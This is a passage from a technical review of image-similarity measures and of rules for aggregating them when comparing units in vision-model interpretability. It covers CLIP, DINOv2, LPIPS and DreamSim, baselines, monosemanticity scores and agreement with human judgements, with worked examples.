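| TID2013 | Degree of distortion | 94.5 | 90.3 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| Sref | Same artistic style | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 97.4 |
| InstantStyle | Same artistic style | 93.2 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 99.1 |

Among the three established measures, DINOv2 leads on the first three benchmarks, CLIP on characters, and LPIPS on distortion and style. LPIPS probably benefits from colour and texture in the style tests. The four images of each Sref style show different subjects, which may cause errors in a measure that gives more weight to the kind of object.

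CLIP leads on characters, but the test may favour it. Song and colleagues made the variants with IP-Adapter, which uses CLIP's image features to steer an image generator towards a reference picture, and varied how strongly it steered.

DiffSim's own results also somewhat overstate its performance, because Song and colleagues searched over layers and noise levels for each task and reported the best setting. Someone comparing a unit's top-activating images doesn't know in advance which setting suits that unit. Song and colleagues also excluded DreamSim because it was trained on human ratings.

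Applying the same alignment to CLIP's internal features raised CLIP's score on Sref from 84.6 to 94.5 and on TID2013 from 90.3 to 96.3, while its score on NIGHTS stayed about the same. With features from the last layer, the aligned version reached only 71.2 on Sref. These may be the most useful results for choosing a distance, because they show that the same encoder can give quite different distances depending on which features a researcher compares and how.

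### Why averages can hide disagreement

Measures that disagree about individual pairs of images can still agree closely about averages. *What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 32 AI systems that continue children's stories, using 900 examples in which each system had to produce the next page's illustration, narration and speech. Across the systems' average scores, DreamSim distance and CLIP similarity had a correlation of −0.982, which is negative because distance falls as similarity rises.

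A simple model shows how little this may imply about single pairs. Suppose that both measures reflect a system's overall quality, but that each also varies from image to image for reasons unrelated to the other. If this variation has a standard deviation k times that of quality across systems, the correlation between averages over n images is

r = −1 / (1 + k²/n)

With k = 4, the model gives a correlation of −0.98 for averages over 900 images (n = 900), −0.36 for averages over nine, a common number to show for a unit, and only −0.06 for single images (n = 1). Averaging removes the variation on which the measures disagree and leaves the quality on which they agree. The real correlation for single pairs may be much stronger than −0.06, but the system averages are not enough to establish it.

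Hyeon and colleagues also warn that many of their systems use one of the same three image generators. A weak generator can therefore lower several averages on both measures at once, so the 32 points are not independent.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) compared images participants generated with the target images they were trying to match. It preregistered both CLIP similarity and DreamSim as measures, and the two gave similar results on average. This agreement supports the study's conclusions about groups of participants, but it doesn't show that the measures are interchangeable for deciding whether two particular images match.

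### Is human similarity one thing?

The evidence suggests that human judgement of similarity is not a single standard. When Fu and colleagues tuned encoders on NIGHTS, nearly every model agreed better with people on BAPPS but worse on THINGS, where people judge photographs of objects from different categories. CLIP and OpenCLIP had done best on THINGS before tuning. General damage from narrow training could explain the decline on THINGS, but not the improvement on BAPPS. Fu and colleagues think that people making quick judgements attend more to appearance than to category.

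When people take longer to compare images, they can judge other kinds of similarity, such as similarity in meaning. *Semantic Similarity Score for Measuring Visual Similarity at Semantic Level* (Fan, Bao and colleagues, 2024) uses human ratings of how similar in meaning the two images are in each of 100,000 pairs. Its measure, SeSS, divides each image into objects, infers the relations between them and compares the resulting graphs. A horse eating grass and a horse standing beside grass could look much alike in a quick comparison but differ in meaning.

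Which distance best matches human judgement depends on the question people were asked. LPIPS does well when people compare distortions of one picture, and CLIP does better when they compare kinds of object. Of the measures Fu and colleagues tested, DreamSim agreed best with people's quick comparisons of different images of the same kind of thing. They did not test SSCD, which is not meant to match human judgement.

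## How is a distance between images turned into a distance between units?

LPIPS, CLIP distance and SSCD each give one distance for a pair of images. If two units have 30 top-activating images each, pairing every image from one unit with every image from the other gives 900 distances. An aggregation rule reduces these to one number, and the choice of rule can reverse a conclusion even when the images and the encoder stay the same.

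### The main aggregation rules

Suppose unit A has the images x_1 to x_m, unit B has the images y_1 to y_n, and s is the similarity between two images. The simplest rule is the average over all cross-pairs:

S_avg(A, B) = (1/mn) Σ_i Σ_j s(x_i, y_j)

The best-match rule finds the most similar of B's images for each of A's images, and averages only those similarities:

S_best(A → B) = (1/m) Σ_i max_j s(x_i, y_j)

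For a distance such as LPIPS, the minimum replaces the maximum. The result can depend on whether A's images are matched to B's or B's to A's. If half of A's images show cats and half show cars, but B's show only cats, every image of B has a good match in A, while A's car images have none in B. Researchers can report both directions or average them.

A third rule averages the embeddings before comparing anything. If E(x) is the embedding of image x, then

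e_A = (1/m) Σ_i E(x_i)

S_mean(A, B) = cosine similarity of e_A and e_B

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) represents each unit by the mean embedding of its images, because averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds that vary between images. *From What to How* also represents each SAE feature of CLIP by a mean embedding, which it compares with the embeddings of text labels.

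The mean-embedding rule needs a single vector per image. CLIP and SSCD produce one, but LPIPS does not, so only the first two rules work with LPIPS. LPIPS therefore requires more computation. Comparing 1,000 units with 30 images each takes about 450 million LPIPS distances, while the mean-embedding rule takes 30,000 embeddings and about 500,000 cosines.

Any of these rules can give more weight to images that activate the unit more strongly. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, use a weighted mean embedding,

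e_A = Σ_i a_i E(x_i) / Σ_i a_i

where a_i is the unit's activation on image x_i. They use it to test whether features that share a parent, such as "tennis racket" and "tennis serve" under "tennis", have similar images. In a weighted cross-pair average, each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two activations. That version needs no embeddings, so it works with LPIPS too.

### The same images under three rules

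Suppose an encoder gives every cat photograph the embedding (1, 0) and every car photograph (0, 1). Unit A fires equally for cats and cars, so its top images are half cats and half cars. Unit B fires only for images at (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two, which might show a cat sitting on a car. Unit C is identical to A.

The similarity between a cat and a car is 0, and each has a similarity of 0.71 to B's images, so every cross-pair between A and B scores 0.71. Between A and C, half of the cross-pairs pair cat with cat or car with car and score 1, while the other half score 0. Their average is 0.5. The mean embedding of both A and C is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as B's images.

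| Rule | A and B | A and C (duplicates) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over cross-pairs | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Cosine between mean embeddings | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best match | 0.71 | 1.0 |

The cross-pair average places A's duplicate farther from A than B is. The mean-embedding rule gives both the same distance from A, and only the best-match rule ranks the duplicate as closer.

The first two rules are closely related. When all embeddings have length 1,

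S_avg(A, B) = ‖e_A‖ ‖e_B‖ S_mean(A, B)

The length of a mean embedding reflects how alike a unit's own images are. It is 1 if they all have the same embedding, and shorter if their embeddings point in different directions. Here it is 0.71 for A and C and 1 for B. The cross-pair average therefore depends on both how alike two units are and how coherent each one is, so a polysemantic unit gets a low score even against its own duplicate. Dividing by the two lengths removes this penalty, but the resulting mean embedding can be the same whether every image is halfway between a cat and a car or half the images show cats and half show cars.

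A different weakness of best match is that it ignores proportions, so a few unrepresentative images can make two units look the same. Suppose one unit's top images are 29 cats and one car, and another's are one cat and 29 cars. Every image has a perfect match in the other set, so the score is 1.0 in both directions, even though one unit responds mostly to cats and the other mostly to cars. The cross-pair average is 0.06 and the mean-embedding similarity is 0.07.

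Weighting by activation also changes the result in this example. If A fires three times as strongly for cats as for cars, its weighted mean embedding is (0.75, 0.25), and its similarity to B falls from 1.0 to 0.89. Its similarity to C, which has the same 3:1 preference for cats, stays at 1.0.

Some human evidence supports the mean-embedding rule. Dreyer and colleagues showed people three sets of ten images, two from one neuron and one from another, and asked which set was the outlier and how similar it was to the others. Similarities between mean embeddings correlated better with people's ratings than similarities computed from individual images. Replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance made no significant difference. But they chose the neurons at random, so the study did not specifically test cases like A and B, in which the mean embedding hides a difference.

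### How many images to use

The single most activating image can misrepresent a unit. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) examined the "Siberian husky" output of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. The validation image that activated it most strongly belonged to the class "Dogsled" and contained several dogs.

Their alternative is to split the dataset into blocks and take the top image from each, for example from 100 blocks of 500 images. This samples a wider range of strong responses than the overall top 100, but it suits common concepts better than rare ones. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. If koalas are scattered at random over 100 blocks, about 60 blocks will contain none, so most of the images selected for a pure koala unit will show other things.

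Dreyer and colleagues use 30 images per neuron. They tested different numbers of images by giving each neuron a text label, generating images of what the label named, and checking whether those images activated the neuron. For ResNet neurons, the labels stopped improving at about 20 images. For VGG neurons, which tend to be less clear, adding images made the labels worse in some settings. This tested the quality of the labels, so the best number of images for comparing two units could be different.

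A fixed number of images suits some units better than others, because a narrow unit may have only a few relevant images and a broad one may have thousands. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* computes a unit's monosemanticity score over every image in a large dataset, weighting each image by how strongly it activates the unit.

When a mean embedding weights every image in a dataset by a unit's activation, many weak responses can outweigh a few strong ones. If the activation is 1 on ten koala photographs and 0.01 on 50,000 other images, the koala photographs have a total weight of 10 and the others 500. Grandien and colleagues avoid this by computing the weighted mean embedding over only a feature's top images.

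### Whole images or activated regions

Some researchers crop each photograph to the part that caused the unit's response. Dreyer and colleagues compute a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the neuron's activation, smooth it, and crop the image to include every pixel above 1% of the peak. They darken the irrelevant parts of the crop for readers but not for the encoder, because a partly blacked-out picture may be unlike anything in the encoder's training data.

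Cropping should help CLIP when the cause of the activation is small, like the cup in the crowded kitchen. It may also make LPIPS less sensitive to layout, since a koala on the left and a koala on the right both end up near the middle of their crops. The SSCD distance between two crops of the same photograph may no longer be small if they show different parts of it.

Cropping can also separate units that respond to different parts of the same photographs. A koala unit and a eucalyptus unit may share many top images, and any of the distances would rate those shared images as identical if they were compared whole. The crops would show fur for one unit and leaves for the other. But the result depends on the heatmap, and a tight crop can remove context that the unit needs to fire.

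*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) crops each neuron's top images to remove background and sorts the crops into clusters, one for each pattern the neuron may respond to. Comparing clusters instead of whole sets would solve the cat–car problem. A's cat and car clusters would match C's cat and car clusters, while B's only cluster would match neither exactly. The result would then also depend on the number of clusters chosen.

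Another option is to keep the whole image but change the similarity measure. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) did this in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* to study why some neurons in monkeys' brains that respond mainly to bodies also respond to certain objects. For each neuron, they fitted a weight w_k for each encoder feature k, so that the weighted sum of the features predicted the neuron's response. They compared two images by multiplying each feature by its weight and taking the cosine similarity of the two weighted feature vectors. For each object that activated a neuron, they then found the most similar picture of a body.

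For example, two images with the features (3, 4) and (3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the neuron depends only on the first feature, the weights are (1, 0), both images become (3, 0), and the similarity rises to 1. Weighting the features is useful for explaining one neuron, but it creates two problems for comparing units. Each unit has its own weights, so comparing two units gives two similarities for every pair of images. In the extreme case where only one weight is non-zero, any two images with a positive value on that feature have a similarity of 1, however different they look.

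### Photographs or feature visualisations

Photographs can only show concepts that the dataset contains. Bykov and colleagues give the example of unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of a CLIP network. Its feature visualisation suggests *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no *Star Wars* images, so the unit's top ImageNet photographs suggest something else. Distances to other units computed from those photographs would be based on the wrong concept.

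Feature visualisations don't depend on a dataset, but they differ greatly from the photographs that the encoders were trained on, which is why Dreyer and colleagues chose photographs. Optimisation can also leave patterns that distort LPIPS and CLIP distances. Visualisations made with the same procedure tend to share colours and textures, which probably makes unrelated units look more alike, so they need a different baseline from the one used for photographs.

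### Baselines from random pairs of units

The baseline for two images is not a suitable baseline for two units, because aggregation changes it. Suppose two units respond to nothing in particular, so that their top images are random photographs with an average cosine similarity of b. The cross-pair average is then also about b, but with n images per unit the mean-embedding similarity is roughly

b / (b + (1 − b)/n)

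With Liang and colleagues' value of 0.47 for CLIP, the formula gives 0.90 for 10 images per unit and 0.96 for 30. Averaging removes what distinguishes the individual images and leaves the component that all CLIP embeddings share.

Without a correction, two units that respond to nothing in particular can look more alike than two units with clear but different concepts, such as koalas and cars. If images within each concept unit have an average similarity of 0.7, and images from different units 0.47, the mean-embedding similarity for 30 images per unit is about 0.66, which is lower than for the two units without a clear concept. Subtracting the dataset's mean embedding from every image's embedding first removes most of this effect.

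Distances between random pairs of real units are a safer baseline. Researchers can draw many pairs from the same layers, apply the same encoder, rule for combining image distances and number of images, and report where the pair of interest falls among these distances. Real units are better for this than random photographs because they reflect how much coherence varies across the model's units. A polysemantic unit is best compared with other polysemantic units.

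When researchers search for a unit's closest partner, the baseline has to account for the search. If scores for unrelated pairs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 1,000 unrelated candidates will score about 0.82 on average, well above the 0.5 of a typical unrelated pair.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a baseline of this kind, although it compares feature directions instead of images. It pairs the features of an SAE trained jointly on several vision models with those of SAEs trained on one model each, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The baseline uses random vectors with the same mean and variance as the real features. The real features matched far better, and the share with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to their partner was 38% for one vision transformer, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for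 SigLIP.

Researchers can also use random pairs to test whether a similarity score correlates with another measure. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) drew 500 random pairs from the 1,000 neurons in the final layer of a ResNet-50. The similarity of two neurons' top ten images had a correlation of 0.44 with the similarity of their automatically generated labels. Few random pairs are likely to be near-duplicates, so this result is only weak evidence about the very high scores that researchers use to claim a shared concept.

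### Correlating activations

It is possible to compare units without any distance between images, by running both on the same images and correlating their activations. Bykov and colleagues turn the correlation ρ into a distance:

d(A, B) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated units, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Pearson correlation is sensitive to a few extreme activations, while Spearman correlation is less so because it uses only ranks. For each neuron in one model, *Complete or Sparse* (2026) takes the largest absolute Pearson correlation with any neuron in another model, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for its vision models.

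Duplicates such as A and C have a correlation of 1 however many concepts they respond to, so this method avoids the problem with the cross-pair average. But the result depends on the dataset. If it contains equal numbers of cats, cars and halfway images, and A does not respond to the halfway images, then A is active exactly when B is not, and their correlation is −1. Taking the absolute value would count them as a perfect match. In a large dataset where most images activate neither unit, the correlation would be close to 0.

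Correlation can also miss a shared concept. A unit that fires only for left-facing koalas and another that fires only for right-facing koalas are never active on the same image, so their correlation is slightly negative. The CLIP distance between their images, however, would be very small. Conversely, units for keyboards and monitors may correlate strongly because the two objects often appear in the same photographs.

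Two units can have similar sets of images without responding alike to each image. Similarly, *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) found that when aligning the concepts of different models, matching the overall distributions did not guarantee agreement on individual inputs.

Bykov and colleagues also propose a distance that uses activations only on the units' top images. They average each unit's activation over A's top images, which gives a vector of two numbers, and do the same for B's top images. The distance is √((1 − c)/2), where c is the cosine between the two vectors. If the averages are (10, 8) on A's images and (8, 10) on B's, the distance is 0.11. If each unit has zero activation on the other's images, as with (10, 0) and (0, 10), the distance is 0.71.

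With this method, they found that ResNet18's outputs for "Broom" and "Safe" were unexpectedly close. Four images activated both strongly, and all four had watermarks. An image distance would probably have missed this connection, because a few watermarks would hardly affect an average over hundreds of broom-safe image pairs. An image distance could also place units too close together. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a zebra's stripes and a striped boarfish's are similar in meaning, but a model that tells the animals apart may process the two patterns very differently.

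The method also works with feature visualisations. These images would be unfamiliar to CLIP or LPIPS, but the method needs no separate encoder. Without a dataset, however, researchers cannot put the activations of different units on a common scale, so adding a constant to all of one unit's activations would change the distance. Bykov and colleagues also acknowledge that neither this method nor correlation accounts for units that detect several concepts.

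### Counting shared images

The other approach without an image distance counts how many images two units have in common. If T_A and T_B are the units' sets of top images, their Jaccard overlap is

J(A, B) = |T_A ∩ T_B| / |T_A ∪ T_B|

The Jaccard index J is 1 for identical sets of images and 0 for sets with no image in common. Two units that share 8 of their top 16 images have 24 different images in total, so J is 8/24, or 0.33. An early example of comparing units by the images they share is *Channel redundancy and overlap in convolutional neural networks with channel-wise NNK graphs* (2021), which measures how far channels overlap in the neighbouring images they select. An advantage of this approach is that researchers can look at the shared images directly.

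Low overlap between two units' top images is weak evidence that the units differ. Suppose a dataset has 1,300 koala photographs, and two units both respond only to koalas but rank the photographs in unrelated orders. Their top 16 will have no image in common about 82% of the time.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* applied this measure to the top 16 images of SAE features. Of about 75.4 million pairs of features, 16,000 shared at least one image, and 20 had an overlap above 0.5. Those 16,000 pairs are about 0.02% of the total, roughly what we would expect from drawing 16 images at random for each feature from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. So little overlap rules out large numbers of exact duplicates, but many features could still respond to the same concept through different photographs. The 20 pairs with high overlap are much more informative,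 because each shares at least 11 of 16 images.

Researchers can compare all the images on which each unit is active, instead of only the top images. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) does this to find neurons in the same layer that are active for the same inputs. The overlap expected by chance then depends on how often the units are active. For two independent units, it is about 0.005 if each is active on 1% of inputs and 0.25 if each is active on 40%.

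This makes overlaps hard to interpret without a baseline. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matched each of 12,288 SAE features from one language model with the closest feature from another. The best overlaps ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. The paper acknowledges that no baseline exists for such comparisons and that its categories, based on this range, only describe the data.

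*SPARC* (2025) compares SAE features by the labels of their images, so the features don't need to have any images in common. It collects the labels of 50 images for each feature and compares the counts. The usual generalised form of Jaccard overlap takes the smaller and larger count for each label, then divides the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. If one feature has 30 cats and 20 cars and another has 20 cats and 30 cars, their score is (20 + 20)/(30 + 30), or 0.67. But this method can only find concepts that the labels name, so it would miss the similarity between two units that both respond to a texture or to watermarks.

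## Does the choice of distance change which units seem to encode a single concept?

A unit seems monosemantic if the images that activate it resemble one another, so researchers can score it by averaging the similarities among those images. Broad results usually hold when the distance changes. For example, sparse autoencoder features look more coherent than the original neurons under both DINOv2 and CLIP. Judgements about individual units and close comparisons between two methods are much less stable.

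### Colour, LPIPS and labels

Klindt and colleagues ran an early direct test. Their interpretability index uses the five images that most strongly activate a unit or direction u:

II(u) = (1/M) Σ_j Σ_k sim(x_j, x_k), with M = 5

The formula divides a sum of 25 terms by 5, so it gives five times the average similarity, but this doesn't affect the ranking of the units. The reported LPIPS values are negative, and a value closer to zero means more similar images.

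Klindt and colleagues tested whether LPIPS agrees with people, using human data from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which released more than 130,000 responses. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participant with a rule that finds each new image's closest match among the nine strongly activating images and picks the new image with the closer match.

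With LPIPS, the rule predicted people's choices with an AUC (area under the curve) of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did this well only in the early layers of a ResNet50. This fits what LPIPS measures, since later layers tend to respond to kinds of object, and photographs of the same kind can look very different. The rest of the analysis therefore used an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10.

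The researchers compared that layer's 256 neurons with clusters of activity found by K-means, an algorithm that groups images by their activations across all the neurons at once. They then repeated the prediction task with three measures of similarity: average colour, LPIPS, and whether two images have the same class label. Clusters were more predictable than neurons under all three measures, though their advantage was largest with colour and smallest with labels.

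Part of this advantage may come from the method. In the paper's appendices, an image activates a cluster more strongly the closer it is to the cluster's centre. Images near the same centre have similar values for all 256 neurons, while a neuron's top images need to share only a high value for that neuron. A cluster's top images could therefore be more alike than a neuron's even in an untrained network, where the researchers did find the same gap. Colour predicted the untrained network's activations well, while labels were better for the trained one. A score based on colour could make untrained units look meaningful.

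LPIPS partly depended on colour in this test. When Klindt and colleagues mapped top-activating images by LPIPS distance, average colour explained much of the layout and class labels explained less. They also used LPIPS alone to compare K-means with a sparse autoencoder. Both scored better than the neurons, and K-means scored best, with an average index of −0.0159 against −0.0188 for the best autoencoder. It is not known whether K-means would still lead with labels.

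The brain recordings show more clearly how the best measure can depend on what is being studied. Klindt and colleagues compared clusters with single voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner records) in brain scans of people looking at thousands of natural photographs. Clusters scored better in every visual area of the participant they analysed. Early areas such as V1 tended to gain more from clustering under the colour measure, while higher areas that respond to faces and bodies gained more under the label measure. If the layers of a vision model differ in the same way, a single distance will make some layers look more coherent than others partly because it suits those layers better.

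### The monosemanticity score

Unlike the five-image index, the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses every image in a large dataset. It first rescales a unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If ã_n is the rescaled activation on image n, and s_nm is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images n and m, the score is

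MS = Σ_{n≠m} ã_n ã_m s_nm / Σ_{n≠m} ã_n ã_m

This is the weighted average that the paper describes in words, but the paper's printed formula divides by N(N − 1), the number of ordered pairs among N images, which gives very different values. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on 100 of 50,000 images and 0 on the rest, and the 100 images have identical embeddings. The weighted average is 1, but the printed formula gives about 0.000004. Some reported scores reach 1.00, which the printed formula could produce only if a unit were fully active on every image and all the images had the same embedding. The reported scores must therefore include the division by total weight.

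When many images contribute, the score nearly equals the squared length of the unit's weighted mean embedding. Calculating it this way takes little compute because it avoids comparing all 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 images.

As with weighted mean embeddings, many moderate responses can outweigh a few strong ones. If a unit has a rescaled activation of 1 on 100 koala photographs and 0.5 on the other 49,900 images, pairs of koalas get only about 0.002% of the total weight, so the unit's score is close to the average similarity of random images. A second unit with the same activations on the koalas but 0 on all other images is scored only on the koalas. It looks monosemantic and the first unit doesn't, although both have the same top-activating images.

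CLIP's original neurons seem to behave like the first unit. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the last layer's neurons have an average score of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of only 0.0002. The neurons are very unlikely to all be equally incoherent, so the score probably measures the dataset's baseline. A neuron's low score is therefore weak evidence about what its top images show.

Sparser autoencoders also score higher. The average score was 0.37 when training allowed one active feature per image and 0.07 when it allowed 50. This could mean that sparsity separates concepts, as the researchers conclude, or that features active on few images avoid the dilution. There is some reason to suspect dilution, because *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit is active and how easily people interpret it.

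### How often people agree with the score

The researchers tested the score with 1,000 questions, answered by 71 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each question showed the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. The units came from CLIP's last layer and from autoencoders trained on CLIP and SigLIP.

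People chose the unit with the higher DINOv2 score in 79% of cases, for gaps between the two scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. Agreement depended strongly on the size of the gap, and the same gap meant different things under the two encoders:

| Gap between the two units' scores | Agreement with DINOv2 scores (%) | Agreement with CLIP scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 56 | 55 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 66 | 81 |
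| 0.2–0.3 | 71 | 93 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 81 | 96 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 85 | 93 |

A gap of 0.25 between two units' scores is strong evidence with CLIP but only moderate evidence with DINOv2, because CLIP scores have a higher baseline and the same differences between units span a narrower range. Gaps below 0.1 are almost no evidence with either encoder. Such gaps are probably common, since the DINOv2 scores of features in a typical last-layer autoencoder have a standard deviation of only about 0.17.

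If every question counts equally, people agreed with each encoder about 81% of the time. The encoders could still disagree with each other on up to about 38% of the questions, if they never differed from people on the same ones. The true figure is probably lower, since both do well on questions with large gaps and badly on questions with small ones. Even so, equal accuracy does not show that the encoders pick out the same units as monosemantic.

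### The same features under DINOv2 and CLIP

The researchers also scored entire layers with both encoders. They used two types of sparse autoencoder. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations, here an average of 20 per image. The Matryoshka type adds a nested structure, in which smaller groups of features must also reconstruct the input without help from the rest. These are the average scores for the last layer of CLIP ViT-L:

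| Units | DINOv2 | CLIP ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.0135 | 0.48 |
| BatchTopK, same width as the layer | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka, same width | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka, 4 times as wide | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Matryoshka, 64 times as wide | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Every autoencoder scores higher than the original neurons with both encoders, but the size of the improvement seems to depend heavily on the encoder. With DINOv2, the Matryoshka autoencoder of the same width scores about 12 times as high as the neurons, but only 1.2 times as high with CLIP.

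Most of this contrast comes from the baselines. Unrelated images have an average similarity near 0 with DINOv2 and near 0.48 with CLIP, and dividing by a number close to 0 makes almost any improvement look huge. Correcting the features' average s for the baseline with (s − b)/(1 − b), where b is the neurons' average, gives 0.15 for DINOv2 and 0.21 for CLIP, so CLIP shows the larger improvement on this scale. A ratio such as "twelve times more monosemantic" therefore depends more on the encoder's baseline than on the features.

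The ranking of the two types of autoencoder is less stable. The paper concludes that the Matryoshka type is better overall, and its DINOv2 results support this. Across five layers and six widths, Matryoshka has the higher average in 25 of the 30 comparisons, ties in four and is lower in one, with averages rounded to two decimal places. With CLIP, it is higher in only 15, ties in seven and is lower in eight. It still has the higher average in most comparisons in the two earlier layers, but its advantage largely disappears near the end of the network. Most of these differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, so a reader could reasonably choose a different method depending on the encoder.

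The highest score also tends to rise with width because wider autoencoders contain more features, and the maximum of a larger sample tends to be higher even if the typical feature is no better. With the widest autoencoders, the best feature scores 1.00 under both encoders, which the paper presents as a benefit of width. In the last layer, however, the average score falls from 0.23 for the Matryoshka autoencoder that is 4 times as wide to 0.13 for the one that is 64 times as wide.

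The worst scores also become more extreme with width. The worst feature of the widest Matryoshka autoencoder scores −0.12 with DINOv2 and 0.09 with CLIP, both well below the baseline for random images. Features that are active on very few images could explain both the very high and the very low scores. If only two images activate a feature, its score is their similarity, so a pair of near-duplicates gives almost 1 and an unusually dissimilar pair gives a very low value. SSCD would help check whether a perfect score comes from a concept or from copies of one photograph.

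### Agreement on models and on individual units

The most direct comparison of distances against human data uses a different score, the machine interpretability score, which automates the choice between two new images. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the score. The later conference version, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports the comparison between LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim in detail.

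The score estimates the probability of choosing the right image. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the nine strongly and nine weakly activating examples, q⁺ and q⁻ the new images that activate the unit strongly and weakly, and s the average similarity between a new image and a set of examples. Then

Δ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

p = σ(Δ / 0.16)

where σ turns any number into a probability. The final score averages p over 20 such tasks. If the strongly activating image has similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the two sets, and the weakly activating one has 0.3 and 0.4, Δ is 0.3 and p is about 0.87.

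The published formula multiplies Δ by 0.16. With cosine similarities, this would limit p to about 0.65, but the reported scores reach 0.99, so the actual calculation presumably divides by 0.16. The researchers chose this constant to match the range of people's scores, using 5% of the units with human data.

They then compared the machine scores with human scores for 767 units from nine models, each based on about 30 people. The table gives the correlation between the two:

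| Similarity measure | Averages over models | Individual units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

All three measures rank models equally well. For individual units, LPIPS accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in human scores (a correlation of 0.50), while DreamSim accounts for almost two thirds. Because the human scores are noisy, the researchers estimate that even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of only about 0.82. DreamSim is close to that limit.

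This is the best evidence that the choice of distance matters for individual units. Averages over a model's units hide the difference, so a study of whole models could use LPIPS without noticing its weakness. Someone using LPIPS to pick a few monosemantic units for closer study would often pick different ones than they would with DreamSim. The comparison leaves out SSCD and tests CLIP only as one of the networks inside DreamSim.

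DreamSim also predicted results for untested units. Zimmermann and colleagues used it to select the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and gave the task to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on random units. The correlation for the new units was 0.85, although choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation more likely.

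The machine interpretability score shows smaller gains from sparse autoencoders than the monosemanticity score does. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the original units averaged 0.912, and autoencoder features scored about the same. In a less interpretable layer of a ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.854 to as much as 0.922. These are different models from CLIP, so their autoencoders may have had less to improve. But the machine interpretability score also uses only the images at the two extremes of a unit's activation, so unlike the monosemanticity score, it doesn't penalise a neuron for being moderately active on everything else. Some disagreements that seem to come from the choice of distance may instead come from which images each score uses.

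### A problem with the human yardstick

The human data behind these comparisons also have a weakness, because people can choose the right image by ruling out the other one, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. If the weakly activating examples all show corn, and one of the new images shows corn, a person can answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to.

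To test this, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry little information about its concept. People should then have scored 50%, the rate expected by chance, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. In the original study, the ResNet-50 had seemed more interpretable than the transformer, at 83% against 80%. But its score is 23 points above its new baseline, while the transformer's is about 26 points above, so the transformer now seems more interpretable.

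The machine interpretability score can benefit from the same shortcut, because its formula includes similarity to the weakly activating examples. Part of its agreement with people may come from identifying what a unit does not respond to. This makes the correlation of 0.80 harder to interpret as agreement about concepts, but it doesn't explain why DreamSim outperforms LPIPS, since both were computed on the same examples.

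Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two other tasks. Participants saw a feature visualisation, nine top-activating images and heatmaps of where the feature was active. Some then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active, and others described the feature in their own words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people to sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers.

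### Coarse and fine similarity

Features were easier to understand in models whose representations matched people's coarse similarity judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement with fine judgements, such as those in NIGHTS, did not help. The table shows the rank correlations across the six models:

| Human similarity judgements | Clicking in the right place | Plausible descriptions |
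|---|---|---|
| THINGS (coarse) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Levels (coarse part) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Levels (fine part) | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| NIGHTS (fine) | −0.41 | −0.47 |

With six models, only the two THINGS correlations in this table are statistically significant, and the researchers tested many possible predictors. The pattern is consistent across both tasks, but confirming it would require more models.

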